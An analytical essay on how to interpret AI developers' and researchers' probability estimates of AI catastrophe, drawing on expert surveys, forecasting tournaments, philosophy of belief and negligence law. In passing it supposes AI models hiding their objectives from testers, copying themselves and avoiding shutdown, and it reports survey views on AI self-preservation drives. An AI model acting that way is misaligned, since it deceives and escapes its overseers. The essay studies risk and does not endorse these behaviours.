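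People who specialize in AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so specialists can't have been a large share. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

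People who never opened the survey are harder to learn about. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and only 12 gave any. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to take attention from other problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspects junior researchers, who get less email, are more likely to answer.

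Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is the best evidence against a large bias from who chose to take part, and it means activists probably didn't produce the figure. But some of these respondents couldn't remember ever thinking about the social effects of such machines, so they can hardly have had a settled opinion about how likely extinction was. They may have written 5% because it seemed a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The wording of a question would probably influence them more than other respondents.

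This bias doesn't affect what a person's estimate shows about that person. Hubinger's estimate is evidence of what Hubinger thinks, regardless of how many of his colleagues ignore survey invitations. More than 2,600 researchers answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, and about half of them gave 5% or more. So about 1,300 researchers gave such an estimate, even if they are unusual in their field.

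### Whether people stick to their answers

If a number expresses a person's real belief, it should stay roughly the same until they learn something relevant. The Harvard event in March 2026 was a small test of this, because Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked 89 people the same question immediately before and after a talk by Soares and a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 61% of respondents chose the same answer both times, 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. People less familiar with the subject changed their answers more often. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change theirs and two lowered it.

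These results probably make the answers look steadier than they were. People chose from seven ranges, some of them 20 percentage points wide, so smaller changes of mind often wouldn't show, and they could easily remember what they had chosen about an hour earlier. But some of those who changed their answer may have heard a good argument, which is a good reason to change a belief. The samples are too small to prove much about experts, though they suggest that people who know the subject have firmer opinions than newcomers. Before the talk, only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimates, so most had an opinion but didn't hold it firmly.

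The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some very skeptical, whose estimates differed by a factor of 250. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the project in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

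That much stubbornness could mean that the participants had real convictions, or that they didn't like to back down from a number once they had given it. One detail favors conviction. The skeptics said in advance that they would raise their estimate tenfold if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, though they thought such a finding very unlikely. Someone who had picked a number at random would have no reason to connect it to evidence.

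### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and can't base it on guesses that reasonable people reject. They add that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". An AI company doesn't need to persuade the public before it tests its own model for another month, so it can't use their essay as an excuse for ignoring its own estimates.

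Someone who refuses to give a number, as Ibrahim did, still has to decide how careful to be. Karger points out that people who make decisions about complex subjects rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. AI Impacts similarly argues that anyone choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. A developer who releases a model without further tests is treating the danger as small enough to accept. If she won't say how small she thinks it is, her colleagues can't easily tell her she is wrong.

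Stated numbers at least reveal differences in what people mean by "optimist" that the word alone would not show. Lina Khan considered herself an optimist at 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%.

Even a developer who knew that the risk of catastrophe was exactly 5% would have to find out what could go wrong before choosing precautions. Harford gives the example of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. They gave too little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect.

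Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

### What a developer's figure shows about the developer

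A developer who sincerely says "maybe 5%" has considered the possibility of catastrophe and isn't certain that AI is safe, even if the number is very rough. AI Impacts similarly argues that even unreliable guesses in its surveys are enough to refute the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

It is harder to tell how far above zero the developer's credence is. Given the experiment with odds, one offhand percentage may not settle the matter. But if she says 5%, a listener can easily check the number before relying on it by asking her again in different words, such as whether she agrees that the chance is 1 in 20, or whether catastrophe seems about as likely to her as drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. If she says yes each time, she can't plausibly claim later that she meant 1 in 30 million. If she says catastrophe is much less likely than that,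 the 5% was a poor guide to what she believed.

A developer may also give a single number although she is torn between two very different ones. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that LeCun is right, in which case she would put the risk at 0.01%, and that Hinton is right, in which case she would put it at 10%. Her credence is the average,

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. She might feel that 5% doesn't describe her opinion, since it is the answer on neither view. But it does reflect how much weight she gives to the possibility that Hinton is right, and she would be wrong to report 0.01% just because that sounds more modest.

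Her reasons matter as well as her number. The factory manager might fear for the boiler because he had a bad dream or because he heard it rattling. His belief could be equally strong in both cases, but only the rattling would give him a good reason to call an engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain what evidence they used and how they reached their figures, and it would be useful to ask developers the same in interviews. One developer might say 5% only because 0% sounded arrogant. Another might say it because her company's models have begun to hide their objectives from testers, which is something she can investigate.

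## What credence lies behind "I don't believe it will happen"

Many developers say that catastrophe is unlikely, or that they don't believe it will happen, but never give a number, so the listener has to guess their credence.

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI developers did. In 1951 the CIA warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

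Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probably not" meant about 30%, and he listed "unlikely" and "we believe that … not" as synonyms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for anything from 0% to 33%, a range that includes both Dario Amodei's 25% and one in a billion.

Even a single survey can define "unlikely" in two ways. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined it as 21–40% in a question about whether AI would greatly speed up technological progress, and as 10–40% in a question about whether users would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices. A respondent who put the chance at 15% in both cases would have had to tick "quite unlikely" for the first and "unlikely" for the second.

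| Scale | "Unlikely" | The next step down |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 20–40% | "Almost certainly not": 2–12% |
| Climate panel | 0–33% | "Very unlikely": 0–10% |
| AI Impacts, question on technological progress | 21–40% | "Quite unlikely": 0–20% |
| AI Impacts, question on AI's reasons | 10–40% | "Very unlikely": below 10% |

Readers don't interpret probability phrases according to official scales. David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's phrases in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that readers also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the event is more serious. So if a company calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 1%, the public may think it means a considerably higher probability.

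The choice of words can also affect what people do. In experiments that Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun published in 1999, people took "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" to mean about the same probability, but were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain". Two developers who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% could leave very different impressions if one says "it's unlikely" and the other says "there's some chance of it".

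### When a credence amounts to a belief

"I don't believe it will happen" is ambiguous. Literally, it means only that the speaker lacks the belief that it will happen. Someone about to toss a coin doesn't believe it will land heads, and doesn't believe it will land tails either. But people normally use the sentence to make a much stronger claim, "I believe it won't happen".

Many philosophers hold that a person believes something when their credence in it reaches some threshold *t* above 50%. Richard Foley named this view the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. If *t* is 90%, a developer who believes that catastrophe won't happen must give it a probability of at most 10%. A developer who merely lacks the belief that it will happen could give it any probability below 90%.

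Nobody has found a principled way to choose the threshold *t*, and it may be quite low in ordinary speech. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that people need much less evidence to believe something than to know it. A football fan can think her team will win while giving it only a 60% chance. If developers talk about AI in the same way, one who gives catastrophe a 40% chance can sincerely say "I don't think it will happen".

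The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is a problem for any threshold short of certainty. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If *t* is 99%, someone who knows this should believe of each ticket that it will lose. If she may also combine her beliefs, she should believe that every ticket will lose, which she knows is false. A bigger lottery creates the same problem for a higher threshold. Kyburg's solution was to deny that people may always combine their beliefs.

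A developer can get into a similar position if an interviewer asks about one scenario at a time. Suppose she thinks there are 20 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 2% chance. She can truthfully say of each that she doesn't believe it will happen. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Other philosophers conclude from lotteries that belief requires more than a high probability. Before the draw, a ticket holder usually won't say flatly that her ticket is a loser. She will say so after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if a misprint is more likely than her ticket winning was. Unlike the odds, the newspaper is evidence about this particular draw. By that standard, a developer who has only a general sense that predicted disasters rarely happen shouldn't flatly assert that AI won't cause one, however low the probability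 she gives. She would need evidence about AI itself, such as a good reason to think a particular design is safe.

### Disbelief when the stakes are high

In a 1992 paper, Keith DeRose imagines a man who plans to deposit his paycheck on Saturday and remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. Normally he would say he knows the bank will be open. But if an important check will bounce unless he makes the deposit in time, he admits that he doesn't know and goes in to ask, although his evidence is the same.

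Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that higher stakes raise the standard for knowing something. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue something similar about belief, which they understand as a disposition to treat something as true in one's reasoning. Critics reply that the stakes change what it is sensible for the man to do, but not what he knows or believes. Ordinary usage may support the critics. David Rose and colleagues tested people in many countries for a 2019 paper and found that the stakes had no clear effect on whether people said that someone knew something.

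Whoever is right, the man should go in and ask. Likewise, a developer who doesn't believe a catastrophe will happen may still be unable to treat the matter as settled. If a test costs $1 million and would prevent a failure costing $1 billion, skipping the test saves money on average only if the chance of that failure is below one in a thousand. A developer who puts the chance at 1% can say she doesn't believe the failure will happen, but her credence is ten times the threshold for skipping the test.

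So disbelief sets an upper limit on a person's credence, normally at one half and perhaps nearer a third, but no lower limit. To see how far below the upper limit people usually are, we have to look at the probabilities they give in surveys.

### The low end of the survey answers

In AI Impacts' oldest survey question, researchers divide 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave 0% to the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 48% gave it at least 10% (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). Nine percent gave it at least 50% (AI Impacts, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, 2023).

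The other 91% thought the worst effect less likely than not, so they could all have said "I don't believe it will happen".

| Probability of an extremely bad effect | All respondents in 2022 | Respondents below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0% | 25% | 27% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% | 30% |
| 10% or more but below 50% | 39% | 43% |
| 50% or more | 9% | – |

Nearly everyone in the second row must have answered 5% or less. The median was 5%, so at least half of all respondents gave 5% or less. Only 25% gave zero. So more of the disbelievers gave at least 10% than gave either zero or a few percent.

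Low answers were more common in 2023, when AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences. The average probability of the worst effect fell from 14% to 9%, and 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%. At most 36% gave exactly zero, because 64% gave some chance to both the best and the worst effect. The low answers did not come mainly from beginners. Among researchers with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave the worst effect at least 5%, about the same share as among all respondents. Among researchers with at least 20 years in their field, the share was lower, at 48%.

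Answers to the questions that ask directly about extinction or severe disempowerment give more detail about the lowest estimates, because respondents don't have to divide 100 points. In 2023 the lower and upper quartiles were 19 percentage points apart when the question had no time limit and 19.9 apart when it asked about catastrophe within 100 years. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, the quartiles were probably 1% and 20% without a time limit, and 0.1% and 20% with one. If so, at least a quarter of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, and at least a quarter put the chance of catastrophe within a century at 0.1% or less.

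Many researchers with low estimates still see a real problem. AI Impacts also showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI could do great damage while pursuing a goal that doesn't quite match what people want. Only 14% said this was not a real problem or not an important one. If these respondents were typical, at least 28% of researchers (42% − 14%) gave the worst effect less than a 5% chance and still thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important.

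### Whether zero means zero

Some of the zeros in 2022 were probably small numbers that respondents rounded down. The five percentages had to add up to 100, and someone who thought the worst effect had a 0.3% chance is unlikely to have entered 0.3% and then 29.7% for another effect.

Very few people could defend a credence of exactly zero. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a catastrophe C after learning some evidence E is

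P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

If P(C) is zero, the whole expression is zero whatever evidence turns up. A researcher who gave catastrophe no chance would have to remain certain that humanity was safe even after watching AI systems take over every army and power station. Most people who write 0% would change their minds long before that, so they mean that the chance is too small to bother with. How small that is varies from person to person.

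Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament could enter numbers as small as they liked. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counts 7 out of 163 (about 4%) who gave exactly zero to extinction through AI by 2100, six of them superforecasters. He calls a zero unreasonable and supposes that they meant "astronomically low". The contrast with the 25% who gave zero in AI Impacts' survey suggests that the answer format produced many of the survey's zeros, though the tournament also had different participants and asked about a narrower outcome.

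### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent June to October 2022 making forecasts, writing out their reasons and arguing with each other in teams. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, quoting The Economist, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe, defined in the tournament as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

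The typical member of either group could say "I don't believe AI will wipe us out this century". Individual forecasters differed from one another far more than the two medians did. If we compound the annual risks Grilo gives over the 78 years to 2100 and leave out forecasts of zero, the median forecast for extinction from AI is about 1%. One forecaster in twenty was below roughly one in a million, and one in twenty was above 37%.

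Part of the superforecasters' confidence came from doubt that very capable AI would arrive soon. When the institute asked them to suppose that it would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction more than quadrupled. They have since turned out to be too doubtful about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

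A superforecaster whose 0.38% estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, since someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The institute found practically no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their views on long-term risks.

Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, and worried less about embarrassment because nobody would soon check a forecast about the distant future. As some evidence for this, they note that the strongest believers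 in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

But the experts who finished may not have been typical. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of superforecasters.

The superforecasters still cared about the risk despite their low estimates. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different threats to humanity, and both groups gave the largest share to AI.

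### Skeptics after eighty hours of discussion

The institute's smaller study, of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, took place in April and May 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 worried participants were domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

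The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' arguments accounted for only a little of that change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun giving attention to AI risk.

The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. Its report illustrates how such an event works with a skeptic who starts at 1%. She thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.37% if it did and 0.41% if it didn't. The two possibilities average out to her present view:

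0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

The event they found that would most narrow the participants' disagreement was independent testers discovering that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. Learning whether this had happened would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments for the risk unpersuasive, but were willing to change their estimates if AI showed dangerous abilities in practice.

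The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive but disagreed about what would follow. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

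The skeptics' 0.12% also covers a narrow range of outcomes, because the institute counted only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI took permanent control and let people live comfortably, that wouldn't count, though AI Impacts would probably call it severe disempowerment.

The groups nearly agreed about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The skeptics' median probability that at least one of these harms would happen was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. So a person who gives catastrophe about one chance in a thousand this century can also think it fairly likely that AI will eventually do humanity terrible harm.

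Several skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another called the danger "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying differently from a 25% chance.

### Two pictures of AI

Some researchers may reject the risk because they picture a different kind of machine. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found that their opinions formed two clusters. In the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. People with the "AI as uncontrollable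 agent" view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think researchers ought to worry about catastrophe.

Those closer to the tool view knew less about AI safety research. Field asked about "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Of those familiar with it, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

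Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Some of that correlation may come from safety researchers, 9% of the sample, who know such terms from their work and are also the most worried. People who become worried for other reasons will probably also read more about safety.

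Field also gave participants a short text to read, either a warning about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they learned the arguments. By contrast, 55% of AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

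In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both (77% + 43% − 100%). The two views are consistent, since someone who thinks the risk is 1% and keeps hearing people say 20% should think the danger both exaggerated and worth a researcher's attention.

The 77% doesn't show how many experts take extinction seriously, because participants could decide for themselves what counted as catastrophic. One wrote that people wrongly imagine a rogue AI when they should think of harms that build up slowly, such as inequality and fake news. The survey was also small, and only about 10% of those invited answered.

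### How low the disbelief goes

People who say "I don't believe it will happen" may have credences that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. AI researchers are usually at the high end of that range. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer was 5%, and the middle half of the answers probably ranged from about 1% to 20%. So when a researcher says this without giving a number, several percent is a reasonable first guess.

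Careful skeptics give estimates roughly ten to a hundred times lower. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the skeptics whom the institute picked for their low estimates ended at 0.12%. Some of the difference comes from their narrower definitions of catastrophe and the 2100 deadline, but the researchers' median was still 5% on a question with a 100-year deadline.

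Outright deniers, such as Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen, hold even lower credences, if the figures published for them are right. Such deniers seem to be rare among people who have had to defend a number, since only about 4% of the tournament's forecasters gave exactly zero. Many of the researchers who wrote 0% in 2022 may be careful skeptics rather than deniers. Asking them whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a billion could show which they are.

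## How small a risk law and safety regulators already require people to guard against

A developer who says "I don't believe it will happen" may give catastrophe a chance of several percent, a tenth of a percent or less. Judges and safety regulators have long decided whether people may ignore risks of that size. Their answers depend on how bad the harm would be and how hard it is to prevent. No court has yet applied their rules to a catastrophe caused by AI.

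Most of the court cases concern negligence. In English and American law, people are negligent if they owe others a duty of care and harm them by taking less care than a reasonable person would.

### When a reasonable person may ignore a risk

In 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house in Manchester. A batsman had driven it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. She sued the cricket club. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided against her. The club knew that a ball might hit someone in the road, but balls had landed there only about six times in 28 years, and few people used the road. Lord Reid, one of the judges, later said that a mathematician would have expected such an injury only once in some thousands of years.

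An AI catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening in the next century could be about as rare. If the chance is the same every year, it is

1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.00051,

or about 1 in 1,950 a year. But the cricketers were risking an injury to one passerby, and even then they only just won. Mr Justice Stewart quotes the main passages in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020). Lord Normand called the issue "finely balanced", and Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable man would not disregard any risk "unless it is extremely small".

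Lord Reid explained the limits of the decision in 1966, in a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. Engineers on a ship called the Wagon Mound had carelessly let furnace oil overflow into the water. The manager of a nearby wharf halted the welding there because he feared a fire, but he resumed it when others assured him it was safe. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something floating in it, and the fire badly damaged two ships. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, so he held that they were not negligent.

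The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, disagreed. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), Lord Reid held that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because they could have stopped the spill at no cost, and letting it continue wasted oil and broke the law.

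So a developer can't ignore a 0.1% risk just because it is small. An engineer who could fix a leak in a model's test environment in an afternoon would need a good reason not to, even if she thought the leak was very unlikely to matter.

The rule applies only to what Lord Reid called a "real risk", not to a possibility so far-fetched that no reasonable person would pay attention to it. Yann LeCun, who considers AI takeover absurd, could argue that it is far-fetched in this sense. A judge might hesitate to agree, because about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance, though LeCun would reply that their fears are unreasonable too.

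Judges sometimes write that harm must be "likely" or "probable" before anyone has to guard against it, but Lord Reid found that they had used "probable" to mean anything from more likely than not to barely more than possible. Such wording therefore does not necessarily excuse people who give catastrophe less than an even chance.

The same fire had led to the opposite result five years earlier, when the owners of the wharf sued. The judge found that the people on the ship couldn't reasonably have known that the oil could burn on water. Lord Reid suggested that the evidence had differed because the wharf's owners had a reason not to prove that the danger was foreseeable. Proving it would have shown that their own manager was careless to resume welding, which at that time would have defeated their claim. Whether a court considers a danger foreseeable therefore depends partly on what the parties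 prove, and a developer who has publicly put the risk at 5% has made foreseeability easier to prove.

A public warning may not be enough of a precaution when people can't avoid the danger. Phoebe Lewis, the claimant in the case that Stewart decided, was walking through a London park in 2014 when a cricket ball hit her in the eye. The first judge awarded her about £17,000 because the council had not put up a warning, but Stewart reversed the decision. The players were in plain view, and anyone could see that a ball might come toward the path. Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risks, but a warning doesn't enable people to avoid human extinction.

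### Probability multiplied by loss

The American judge Learned Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he could have noticed the leak and called for help from two nearby tugs that had pumps.

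In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for not taking the precautions if

B < P × L.

Hand found the owner of the Anna C partly responsible for the sinking, so the owner couldn't recover all its losses from the other companies. He counted the attendant's confinement as part of the burden, along with money. He wrote that the barge must not be the attendant's "prison", and he required someone to be aboard only during working hours in daylight.

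For human extinction, the loss is about 8.3 billion lives. Multiplying by the probability gives the expected deaths:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5% | 415 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| 0.01% | 830,000 |

The 5% that AI researchers typically gave in 2023 also covers severe disempowerment, which people might survive. A researcher who mostly had disempowerment in mind should expect far fewer than 415 million deaths. But the table leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

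A single precaution will rarely remove the whole risk, so a developer should compare its cost with the loss it would prevent. If a new test lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, it would save 830,000 expected lives. US government agencies often value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Even at $1 million a life, the test would be worth $830 billion, about ten times what Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public.

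On these figures, Hand's formula would require almost any precaution that was sure to have some effect. Some philosophers object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The formula's result also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Hand himself later wrote, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the burden was the only one of the three factors anyone could ever put a number on, and that often even this was impossible.

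The burden can be very large too. Suppose that delaying AI research by a year would lead to a million deaths (an invented number) because new medicines would arrive later. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save only 830,000 expected lives, and the formula wouldn't require it. If it lowered the chance by 0.1 points, it would save 8.3 million, and the formula would require it. A developer could reply that if her company waits, a less careful rival will build the technology first, so the delay would save nobody. That may be a good argument against a long pause by one company, but it doesn't excuse neglecting cheap precautions that don't slow the company down.

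British law allows such arguments. The Compensation Act 2006, which Stewart quotes, lets a judge consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity". But in *Bolton v Stone* Lord Reid had refused to count the difficulty of precautions in the cricket club's favor if the risk was substantial. If people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he wrote, "it should not be played there at all". In the Wagon Mound case he accepted cost as a reason for neglecting a risk, but only a small one. On his approach, a developer who thinks her work carries a substantial risk and can't reduce it should stop, however expensive stopping is.

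### Why sincere disbelief is no defense

In 1835 an English farmer named Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself. People disagreed about whether this stack would burn, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. When someone advised him to take it down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack, which may have made matters worse. The hay caught fire, and the fire destroyed two of his neighbor's cottages.

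In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove's lawyer argued that his client had honestly used his best judgment and shouldn't have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this. He said that if each person had to be only as careful as their own judgment suggested, the standard would vary as much as the length of people's feet. The jury should instead ask what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

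An executive who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% can still be negligent, because a court would ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen and done. That person would know about the surveys, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and whatever the company's own tests had found. An executive who thinks the warnings are wrong has to show that ignoring them was reasonable, which it may be if the evidence against them is good enough.

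Expert disagreement can help a defendant. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), an English doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is usually not negligent, even if other doctors reject it. The House of Lords added in 1997 that the practice must have a logical basis. A developer who agreed with LeCun could make a similar argument, since LeCun is one of the most distinguished people in the field. The developer would find it harder to argue that a precaution was unnecessary just because no rival took it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held two tugs at fault for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

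### Why recklessness depends on what a person knows

Recklessness is more serious than negligence. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial risk without a good enough reason. In many American states, juries can make a reckless defendant pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

On April 20, 1997, Nathan Hall finished his shift as a ski lift operator at Vail, Colorado, and skied straight down a steep, bumpy slope. Going very fast and out of control, he flew off a knoll, hit another skier, Allen Cobb, and killed him. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. A county court dismissed the charge because it didn't consider his skiing dangerous enough, and a district court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that skiing too fast has less than a 50% chance of killing anyone.

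In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court reversed the district court's decision. It held that a risk of death can be substantial even if death is less likely than not, and that how substantial a risk is depends on the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. The court gave the example of pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone's head and pulling the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is clearly substantial. Skiing is usually far less deadly. A detective who had worked in the county for eleven years knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. But few people ski as Hall did that day, and the court sent the case to trial.

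A charge of recklessness therefore depends on whether the person knew there was a substantial risk, and a developer doesn't answer it by saying "I don't think it will happen." Hall presumably didn't think he would kill anyone, but the court said that jurors could infer from his training as a ski racer that he knew of the risk. If a developer had told a journalist that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, jurors would have more direct evidence of the developer's knowledge.

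The jury convicted Hall only of criminally negligent homicide, and he received 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. In Colorado, someone commits that crime by failing to notice a substantial risk they should have noticed. The verdict suggests the jurors weren't convinced Hall had consciously disregarded the danger.

A developer's 10% estimate of catastrophe wouldn't be enough to prove recklessness. The estimate might cover AI from every company over many decades, while the case would concern what one company did with one model. Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for the next decade but thought the risk from current models was low, so his estimate wouldn't show that he thought releasing one of them was dangerous. Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs an operation with a one in six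 chance of killing the patient isn't reckless if the patient would die without it and consents.

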